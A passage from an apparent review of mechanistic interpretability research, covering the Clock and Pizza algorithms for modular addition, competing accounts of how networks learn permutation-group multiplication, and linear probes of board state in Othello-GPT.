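In each row, at least one other circle still gives a usable score. Zhong and colleagues checked this by keeping only chosen circles in the embedding. With one circle, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right overall and none right at particular differences between a and b. With all three, it got 91.4 per cent right.

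The embedding also contained three fainter circles, each at double the frequency of a main one. Numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a main circle are close together on its fainter counterpart, so these "accompanying pizzas" work best where the main circles fail. With all six circles, the network got every sum right. Removing the three faint ones from the trained network lowered its accuracy to 99.7 per cent, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that they hardly mattered by the end of training.

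### Two measures that separate Clock from Pizza

The evidence for two algorithms came from comparing two one-layer transformers. Model A had constant attention, which mixes the two inputs in fixed proportions, while Model B had ordinary trainable attention, like Nanda's network. Both learned circular embeddings and both added perfectly. (Zhong and colleagues once swap the two names, calling A the Clock and B the Pizza, but their data consistently show the reverse.)

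They isolated each of Model A's main circles and compared the resulting logits, for every a, b and c, with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The formulas overlap, so the second figure doesn't mean that the network was three-quarters Clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from the Pizza formula and found that Clock terms still explained 81 per cent of their variance. The result that matters is therefore the Pizza formula's near-perfect fit.

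To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b:

s = average of sim(∂Q/∂Eₐ, ∂Q/∂E_b)

Here Q is the logit of a candidate answer, Eₐ and E_b are the two embeddings, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and s is 1. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of a's embedding by those of b's, so the effect of changing one depends on the other, and s is lower.

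Distance irrelevance looks only at the logit of the correct answer:

q = (average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same a − b) ÷ (its spread among all pairs)

Spread here means standard deviation. In an ideal Pizza with one circle, the correct logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so pairs with the same a − b have identical correct logits and q is 0. If the difference has no influence, q is close to 1.

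| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (trainable attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles only | 91.4% | 100% |

When the measures disagreed, Zhong and colleagues took low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza. They used symmetric gradients only to rule out a Clock.

### The claimed phase transition

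Next they built networks between the two designs. A setting called the attention rate, α, blended the learned attention pattern M with a constant pattern J:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

An attention rate of α = 0 gives Model A, and α = 1 gives Model B. In one-layer networks of width 128 with randomly chosen attention rates, both measures changed sharply at a threshold rate, with Pizzas below it and Clocks above. Zhong and colleagues called this a phase transition. The threshold was higher in wider networks, which they attributed to the MLP gaining more from extra width than attention does.

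Full attention did not always produce a Clock. "The Clock and the Pizza" reports a full-attention network of width 1,024, obtained after several tries, that scored as a clear Pizza (0.995 on gradient symmetricity and 0.156 on distance irrelevance). A Pizza-like pattern also appeared early in the training of a full-attention network and then faded. The paper's main plots include only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The rest seemed to have embeddings shaped like lines or looping curves, so the contrast between Clock and Pizza described a minority of the networks trained.

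### What the MLP does

Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP doubles the angle, mainly by running it on every input and examining the outputs. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated how the MLP does this. They trained constant-attention networks on sums mod 59 and closely studied one with 512 neurons and four key frequencies.

Each neuron had one main frequency, the same in its input and output weights. Its input phase φ fixed which direction of the midpoint excited it most. Its output weights formed a wave over the candidate answers, and the phase of that wave was almost exactly 2φ. The neurons' phases were also spread fairly evenly round the circle. Together, these patterns match an integral:

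∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running once round the circle. The left side contains the half angle w(a + b)/2, which is what averaging supplies, and the right side contains the full angle w(a + b). A neuron with phase φ contributes the value of the curve at that φ, like one rectangle in the usual schoolbook way of estimating the area under a curve. Adding up the neurons approximates the integral.

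For the four frequencies in this network, the sum over neurons differed from the true integral by only 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on all the pairs. This limit was loose, at 48 to 70 per cent, but the calculation would have given no useful limit if the weights had lacked this structure. In 100 of 151 networks with different random seeds, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Within those 100, the error stayed below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies the networks used. The account therefore fits most constant-attention networks, but not all of them.

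They also ran into a puzzle. Constant-attention networks were supposed to be Pizzas, yet the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in the main network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. The explanation lies in a weaker second wave in each neuron. A ReLU can be split into half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and for the absolute-value part alone the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent. But about 84 per cent of neurons, across all the seeds, had their second-strongest wave at twice the main frequency. These waves add a term proportional to

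−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

For 1 + 7 mod 12, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the correction term raises the score of the right answer where the main Pizza term is zero. If the correction has 0.42 times the weight of the main term, for instance, the correct answer's total stays between about 0.4 and 0.7 for every pair, so the result looks much like a Clock.

Up to a constant, the formula matches the one Zhong and colleagues gave for their accompanying pizzas. They judged those circles unimportant because removing them barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. Yip and colleagues looked at the logits themselves, where the correction is large. Their result also undermines identifying the algorithm by its outputs. A network without trainable attention cannot use attention to multiply its inputs, yet it can still produce Clock-like logits.

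### One template for every network

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, most of them at McGill University, looked for what all the networks have in common. They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including both of Zhong's designs, and fitted simple waves to the neurons. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron's ReLU was close to the sum that Gromov had used, cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), with no product of the two waves. Nanda and colleagues had fitted products of sines and cosines to the neurons' outputs. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a ReLU applied to a sum of two waves creates product terms. But if the input to the MLP contains only sums, attention has not done the multiplication that the Clock requires.

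The fits also passed a causal test. McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' values with the fitted waves in ten networks for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over a large part of that range, with both trainable and constant attention. Deeper layers of transformers needed waves in a + b, so the claim about simple sums holds only for the first layer.

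From this they proposed one algorithm for all the networks, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number between 0 and 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Numbers that share a remainder are evenly spaced, and a neuron whose frequency divides the modulus can respond to exactly such a set. No frequency divides a prime modulus, but a neuron still responds to numbers that lie close together on its own circle, a set that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Several frequencies together single out one answer.

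A calculation based on randomly chosen frequencies suggests that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. With one choice of the calculation's adjustable settings, the number is the natural logarithm of the modulus, which is 4.7 for Nanda's modulus of 113. His main network used five. This agreement is weak evidence because other settings give different numbers, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know which settings are realistic. Better evidence is that the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly logarithmically over a wide range of moduli. Networks trained on sums mod 66 also tended to use frequencies that divide 66, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

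The proposal is so general that a real Clock and a real Pizza would both satisfy it. Its central theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that neurons respond to waves, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix. At this point they still described the Clock and the Pizza as two different circuits that carry out the same abstract algorithm. They did explain the looping embeddings that Zhong and colleagues had set aside as possible further algorithms. The loops appeared when a plot paired waves from two different frequencies, and pairing the waves correctly produced circles again.

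### The same disc in both models

In December 2025, much of the same team went further and argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that Clock and Pizza networks compute the sum in the same way. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's pre-ReLU activations form across all input pairs.

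The two algorithms should produce different shapes after the attention layer. In a Clock, all pairs with the same answer should share one point on the edge of a circle, whereas in a Pizza the midpoints should fill a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong's own trained models and found the disc in both the Pizza and the Clock (Model B). Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in each group they plotted. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because Model B was the standard example of a Clock and differences in training between the two teams can't explain the result.

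Their theorem explains why a disc would appear. It assumes that each first-layer neuron receives the sum of one wave in a and one in b, and that the two phases φ₁ and φ₂ have the same distribution, since a + b = b + a. It also assumes at least two neurons per frequency and phases spread over a continuous range. The activations form a disc if the two phases in each neuron are equal, and otherwise a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of a and b separate.

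A Clock is impossible under these assumptions, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that it "does not occur naturally in practice". The theorem alone can't establish this, because its assumption that neurons receive only sums already excludes the Clock. The support comes from measurements of trained networks, and it is good but not perfect. With trainable attention, a few neurons also carried a wave in a + b, and the paper's appendix describes attention as a weak source of multiplication. Also, phases that are only nearly equal would strictly give a very flat torus instead of a disc.

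Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured how nearly equal the phases are by recording the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. If the phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal where a = b. They compared four designs: constant attention, trainable attention, an MLP that receives the sum of the two embeddings, and an MLP that receives them concatenated. They report training 703 networks across the four designs in the main text, but 703 of each design in the appendices, which would make 2,812.

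The results for constant and trainable attention were very similar, though the difference is statistically significant. The distance between their distributions was 0.034, where 0 means identical. The MLP with summed embeddings was 0.097 from constant attention and 0.124 from trainable attention, and the MLP with concatenated embeddings was 0.199 from constant attention and 0.172 from trainable attention.

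A second test covered networks with one, two and three layers, with 100 seeds for each depth. It counted the holes in the shapes that the activations formed, to distinguish discs, which have no hole, from circles, which have one. Both attention designs mostly formed discs in the first layer and moved towards circles in later layers.

The re-test of Zhong's two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, gave less clear results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Some individual networks with different attention had similar scores, so neither measure always identifies the design. As groups, however, the designs differed by 0.775 on gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference, and by 0.208 on distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja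 and colleagues nevertheless conclude in the text that the designs are "very close to each other under all metrics". They also say that both are far from vector addition, which is hard to reconcile with their main claim, because vector addition produces the disc.

The tests may conflict partly because they detect different things. The disc describes where most of the variance lies, whereas a gradient can reflect a small contribution from attention that changes with the inputs. As for distance irrelevance, Yip's doubled frequencies show how a network can start from a disc and still produce logits that hardly depend on a − b. McCracken and colleagues saw faint secondary frequencies in a Clock network too, but none of these papers tests whether such frequencies account for Model B's score of 0.85.

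### Networks that keep the inputs apart

The MLP with concatenated inputs is the exception to the disc. Its first layer has separate weights for a and b, so the two phases can differ, and its activations form a torus. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens this torus into the disc. The flattening loses information, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 end up at the same point on a disc. They remain distinct on the torus, so the network has no weakness on opposite numbers. Gromov's hand-built network, whose neurons also had separate phases for a and b, is of this kind.

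Zhong and colleagues noticed in 2023 that concatenating the inputs gave very high distance irrelevance, even without attention, and left this for later study. Sager and colleagues, working mainly in Zurich, have since trained a much larger set of such networks. These were two-layer MLPs trained on sums mod 31 with different learning rules, the methods for turning errors into weight changes. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network in their main comparison, and above 0.97 for all the other rules that led to generalisation. Adding Pizza terms to a Clock fit raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 on artificial Pizza logits.

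These networks are about as far from a Pizza as possible by Zhong's criteria. They show that a high score on distance irrelevance can come from the way a network receives its inputs. They don't contradict Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, because these networks receive concatenated inputs. They also don't support the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, with attention multiplying the inputs, because an MLP has no attention. Even a Clock without attention describes them imperfectly, since Clock terms explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the logits of the networks trained with the standard rule.

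### One algorithm or two

Whether the Pizza algorithm differs from the Clock depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" includes. McCracken and colleagues blame much of the confusion on researchers comparing networks at different levels of description. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the physical parts that carry out those steps.

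Clock and Pizza are broadly the same algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described. Their finding survives because it depends on the MLP's output, which follows cos(w(a + b)) whether attention multiplies the inputs or the MLP doubles the angle of their midpoint.

The dispute is about the step that produces the angle. The evidence here also favours a single method for both kinds of attention, one closer to the Pizza. Model B shows the disc, and networks with trainable attention keep working when sums of simple waves replace their first-layer neurons. The important distinction seems to be between networks that add their inputs early and networks that keep them separate, which isn't the distinction Zhong and colleagues drew. However, nearly all the evidence against a separate Clock comes from one group, which tested Zhong's models but not Nanda's original network.

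Trainable attention still makes the gradients less symmetric and gives some neurons a wave in a + b. Zhong's measures therefore detect a real difference, but it looks like a difference of degree.

The Pizza algorithm has held up for networks with constant attention, with Yip's doubled frequencies as a refinement. Later tests have overturned the claim that trainable attention produces a separate Clock algorithm, at least in the networks examined so far.

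## Rival explanations of how networks learn other group operations

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, and researchers soon asked whether networks learn other group operations in the same way. In 2023, two teams analyzed the same kind of network, trained on the same task, and reached different conclusions about how it worked. In 2024, a third team found that each had identified part of the mechanism. It also used its own explanation to prove mathematically how accurate a network is.

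### Groups, representations and cosets

A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. One element, the identity, leaves all others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition mod 12, where 0 is the identity and 4 is the inverse of 8.

The ways of rearranging n objects form a permutation group, Sₙ. The product xy means doing y first and then x. The order matters. Swapping the first two of the cards ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but doing the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB. S₅ has 120 elements, so a network has to learn 120 × 120 = 14,400 products.

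A representation assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination, ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). On the clock, each hour can stand for a rotation by 30 degrees. For permutations, the simplest useful example is the sign, a 1×1 matrix that is +1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Another representation uses the 5×5 matrices that reorder a list of five numbers. These matrices leave any list of equal entries unchanged, and removing the direction those lists span leaves 4×4 matrices, called the standard representation.

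A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and a coset is a shifted copy of it. On the clock, 0, 3, 6 and 9 form a subgroup, and adding 1 gives the coset 1, 4, 7 and 10. In S₅, the 24 permutations that leave the fifth card in place form a subgroup, and the 24 that move it to first place form one of its cosets.

### Scoring answers by a trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn any group operation through its irreducible representations. On their account, the embeddings supply ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and the output weights score each candidate answer c by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

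score of c = tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, and abc⁻¹ is the identity when c = ab. In modular addition, abc⁻¹ becomes a + b − c, and ρ(a) is the rotation matrix with rows (cos(wa), −sin(wa)) and (sin(wa), cos(wa)). Both diagonal entries of ρ(a + b − c) are cos(w(a + b − c)), so the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the formula from the Fourier algorithm.

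In S₅, the trace of a 5×5 permutation matrix is the number of cards that the permutation leaves in place, and the trace in the standard representation is one less. The score of c is therefore the number of cards that c and ab put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2.

Chughtai and colleagues examined a network with 128 hidden ReLU neurons, trained on S₅. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in its logits, and removing the remainder did not hurt performance. The same two representations accounted for almost all the embeddings. Seven neurons used the sign representation, 119 used the standard representation, and two never fired.

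The explanation is weakest on the multiplication. The product ρ(ab) made up only 11.3 per cent of the variance of the standard neurons, while separate terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) made up 77 per cent. Ablations showed that the product mattered. Removing its standard part raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of random guessing, whereas removing the separate terms changed nothing. But these results don't explain how ReLU neurons multiply two matrices.

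The universality hypothesis in the paper's title is that different networks learn the same features and circuits for similar tasks. Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used the trace algorithm, though not all with the same representations. In 50 runs on S₅, networks most often learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard, but some learned more. The team had expected networks to prefer smaller matrices, but some learned 5×5 representations, and networks favoured the standard representation over another that also has 4×4 matrices. The paper calls this weak universality, meaning that networks share a family of algorithms but the particular circuits vary from run to run.

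### Neurons that respond to cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. They plotted what each neuron received from the left and right inputs before its ReLU, and noticed that the values fell into a few tight clusters, each a coset of some subgroup. S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, few enough to check every one for every neuron. For each check, they added up the neuron's variance within each coset and divided the total by its overall variance. In the median S₅ network, this ratio was below 0.00001 for 104 of the 128 neurons.

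In one of their examples, x and y each rearrange five cards in a row, and the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The right input, y, moves the fifth card to some place, and the neuron receives the negative of that place's value. The left input, x, moves a card from some place to first place, and the neuron receives that place's value. If the two places are the same, the values cancel, and xy moves the fifth card to first place. If they differ, the sum isn't zero. The neuron fires when the sum is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed can fire when it is negative.

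When a neuron fires, it rules out one coset, and its output weights raise the scores of the answers outside that coset. The 25 combinations of starting place and final place together identify every permutation in S₅.

Stander and colleagues argued that this explained most of the evidence for the trace algorithm. In their account, the logits reflect how many cosets ab and c share. For the cosets in this example, that is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, which equals the standard trace plus one, so the logits alone can't distinguish the two theories. They found no stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the 1×1 sign. They also pointed out that S₅ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, so the two descriptions can't be equivalent. The dispute was friendly, and their acknowledgements thank Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear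 of offending [him]".

### Causal tests that another algorithm also passes

Stander and colleagues first removed the neurons that did not concentrate on cosets. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and fell to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. They then altered the networks in ways that should help or hurt a coset circuit. For example, swapping the two embeddings or reversing the sign of one input should ruin the circuit, but reversing the signs of both inputs should have no effect. The results matched their predictions.

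Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these alterations on networks trained to add mod 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are 0 alone and the whole group, so the networks can't be using cosets in the way Stander's team described.

| Alteration | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition mod 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
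|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Each alteration had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Even the improvement from absolute values, which Stander and colleagues had called "a very strange property" that the trace algorithm doesn't predict, appeared in both, with the average loss falling from 0.071 to 0.0045 on addition mod 53. Passing these tests therefore did little to confirm the coset explanation, although failing them could have refuted it. A looser version of the theory might cover both groups, since McCracken and colleagues later found approximate cosets in networks with prime moduli, but Stander's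 team had proposed exact subgroups.

### Vectors that the matrices rearrange

Wu and colleagues then worked out which combinations of a representation's entries each neuron uses, a detail that the trace account had left open. The weights came from a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves, which the paper calls a ρ-set. In a network trained on S₄, the vectors were the four corners of a tetrahedron. For the standard representation of S₅ they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's weights for the left input x, the right input y and a candidate answer z are, up to scaling,

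left: bᵀρ(x)a  right: −aᵀρ(y)b′  output: −bᵀρ(z)b′

where b and b′ belong to the ρ-set and a is a vector shared by all the neurons in the circuit. The circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of b and b′.

The card example fits this formula, with b standing for first place, b′ for fifth place and a for the list of values 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. Stander and colleagues hadn't shown that the neurons share one such list. They had said only that the output weights are lower inside the coset than outside it, and many networks that fit their description would give wrong answers.

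With these details in place, the score of z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z = xy. A network that follows the formula exactly treats all 14,400 pairs alike, so if it gets one right, it gets them all right. The right answer scores highest because the neurons that would lower its score most have inputs that cancel, so they don't fire. For a wrong answer, some of the neurons that lower its score by a large amount do fire.

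Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they come from a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Each of the earlier teams had found one of these conditions, and neither implies the other. Weights that are constant on cosets can mix several representations, and Stander and colleagues couldn't explain why their neurons used only one. A later proof by He and colleagues explains this for networks with squaring neurons. It also shows that training produces coefficient matrices built from two vectors, as in the formula above.

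The new account may also explain why networks favour the standard representation over the other one with 4×4 matrices. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors and needs 25 neurons, whereas the other's has ten and needs 100. Wu and colleagues report that ranking the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set matches the order of how often the 50 earlier networks learned them. The match is less impressive because three of the six representations were about equally common.

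### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation that is right should make a network's accuracy easier to prove. Jason Gross, one of the four researchers on the ρ-set paper, had already tried this with other colleagues in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The method uses a program, the verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only make it lower. For group operations, the verifier has four steps:

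1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which its right answers beat all others.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than that difference. The real network must get these right.

Checking every pair gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful verifier must also be faster than that. The ρ-set explanation saves time in step 2 because the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so checking one pair is enough.

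Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 networks trained on S₅, all with an actual accuracy of about 100 per cent. Their ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but the average guarantee across all 100 was 50.4 per cent, because most of the others got a bound of zero. Another 45 networks didn't fit the explanation, either because their neurons didn't share one vector a or because some pairs of b and b′ were missing. The average guarantee for the 55 that did fit was 91.7 per cent.

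The coset verifier gave a bound of zero for every network. This is weaker evidence against the coset account than it looks, because Wu and colleagues, who proposed a rival account, wrote the verifier and had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a calculation. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. They tried to be fair, for instance by training networks without a bias term, which isn't part of the coset account. They reported no bound for the trace algorithm, whose multiplication step was still a black box.

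A high bound is therefore strong support for an explanation, while a bound of zero may reflect a clumsy proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) favours the method for rewarding both accuracy and simplicity, since causal interventions don't measure simplicity. The team also used the method to find where their own explanation failed. It may not extend far beyond toy networks, though. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the build-up of small, patternless errors as a key obstacle, and larger networks have more places for them to occur.

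### How far both papers were right

Lan and colleagues cite this dispute in arguing for common auditing standards. They call the two earlier papers "partially correct" but say the papers' experimental methods make them impossible to compare.

The first part of that verdict is fair. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that used single representations and concentrated on cosets. Chughtai and colleagues were also close to the correct formula for the logits. The ρ-set formula computes a score by comparing ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) with a fixed matrix, and the score reduces to their trace if that matrix is a multiple of the identity. This may be why the traces explained most, but not all, of the variance. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the neurons combine the inputs. Stander and colleagues explained much of this, but overstated their result by claiming to have "completely"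 reverse-engineered the networks.

Stander's team deliberately used the same architecture as the previous study and, for S₅, the same task. Wu's team used both again and compared the explanations directly. The teams before Wu's had looked for different patterns in the weights, and much of their evidence was compatible with both theories. Shared standards might have helped if they had required tests that could distinguish the two theories.

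Both teams' observations about single neurons have held up, and later work has refined both proposed mechanisms. It is still unclear how the networks that don't fit the ρ-set account work.

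## Board positions inside Othello-playing models

Whether a move in Othello is legal depends on the whole game so far. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. They reported that they could read the board from the network's activations, that the network used this information to predict moves, and that it encoded the board nonlinearly. A follow-up study soon overturned the claim about nonlinearity. Since then, researchers have mostly debated the stronger claim that the network has a coherent model of the game.

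### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so the move that placed it doesn't determine its current colour.

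The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with eight attention heads each and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can put a disc. Li and colleagues did not give it the rules or the board's layout, so it had to learn, for example, that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games between people, of which they had about 140,000. Both versions were trained to predict the next move, regardless of whether it helped a player win.

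On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on games it could not have memorised. They acknowledge that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some of the positions may have appeared in the training data.

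### Why the board looked nonlinear

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Some probes were linear and others were small MLPs with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate for each kind across the network's layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship network | Synthetic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
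| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on an untrained one, while the nonlinear probes recovered nearly the whole board from the network trained on synthetic games. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

A nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, so it could have computed the board from traces of the moves. The untrained network is a useful check because its activations also carry these traces, and nonlinear probes recovered almost nothing more from them than linear probes did.

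Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used its internal representation of the board. They chose one tile to change in a position and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new board. They had to repeat the edit at each layer from the middle of the network to the end. In one example they plotted, after a single edit, the next layer restored the original disc.

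If the edited board has N legal moves, a network that uses the board should give its N highest scores to exactly those moves. Li and colleagues counted as errors any illegal moves in the top N and any legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so recalling similar games couldn't explain the result. There the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

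### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda found that the problem was the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe could read the board almost perfectly. Andrew Lee ran the experiments, and Martin Wattenberg was one of the original Othello-GPT team.

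Suppose a black disc stays where it is for two turns. When black is to move, it is "mine", and when white is to move, it is "yours". Let r be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = r × t

A linear probe that has r and t to work with can only compute a weighted sum, ar + bt + d. To classify colours, this score would have to be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one:

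| Disc | Player to move | Colour | Condition on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine (r = 1) | Black (t = 1) | Black | a + b + d > 0 |
| Yours (r = −1) | White (t = −1) | Black | −a − b + d > 0 |
| Mine (r = 1) | White (t = −1) | White | a − b + d < 0 |
| Yours (r = −1) | Black (t = 1) | White | −a + b + d < 0 |

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives 2d > 0, and adding the two for white discs gives 2d < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. A probe with a hidden layer can in effect multiply r by t, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded. Separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns would also work, because t is constant within each set of turns.

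The same reasoning explains why the linear probes did so badly. Li and colleagues report that a probe that always guesses "empty" is wrong 52.95 per cent of the time, so about 53 per cent of tiles hold a disc. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right 47 + 26.5 = 73.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes scored 75 to 80 per cent, so they were finding the empty tiles and little else.

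Two other teams have confirmed the difference between the labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network on random games. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which appeared this month and re-tests published probing results, used the network that Li and colleagues had released. Where a team probed several layers, the table gives the highest accuracy.

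| Probe and labels | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues | *How High Is 0.6?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% | not tested | 89.2% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Nonlinear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | not tested | 98.5% |

With relative labels, a nonlinear probe does no better than a linear one. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this result settled whether the probe or the network computed the board. That seems right, because a linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which cannot determine which discs have flipped.

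Hazineh and colleagues also explain why the network would code discs by relative colour. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that codes discs as "mine" and "yours" can learn one rule for legal moves instead of the two it would need for black and white. The attention heads fit this explanation, since both teams found heads that attend only to every other move, and so to one player's moves. In the third and fourth layers of Hazineh's network, almost every head did this.

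Nanda and colleagues concluded from this that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing or hard to read, because a probe tests only for what a researcher thinks to look for. Black and white are the obvious categories to a person watching the game, but a probe trained on them gave the wrong impression of how the network stored the board.

### Editing the board by adding a vector

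If the board is linear, changing it should take only addition. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that tile to the residual stream at every layer:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

Here α sets the size of the push. They used the same kind of test as Li and colleagues and added one in which they erased a disc.

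| Average errors per position | No edit | Nonlinear edit (Li's method) | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a linear probe's direction to the model's activations edits its board representation at least as well as gradient descent through a nonlinear probe. Baldwin (2024) independently rebuilt the linear probes in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* and also reports nearly perfect edits.

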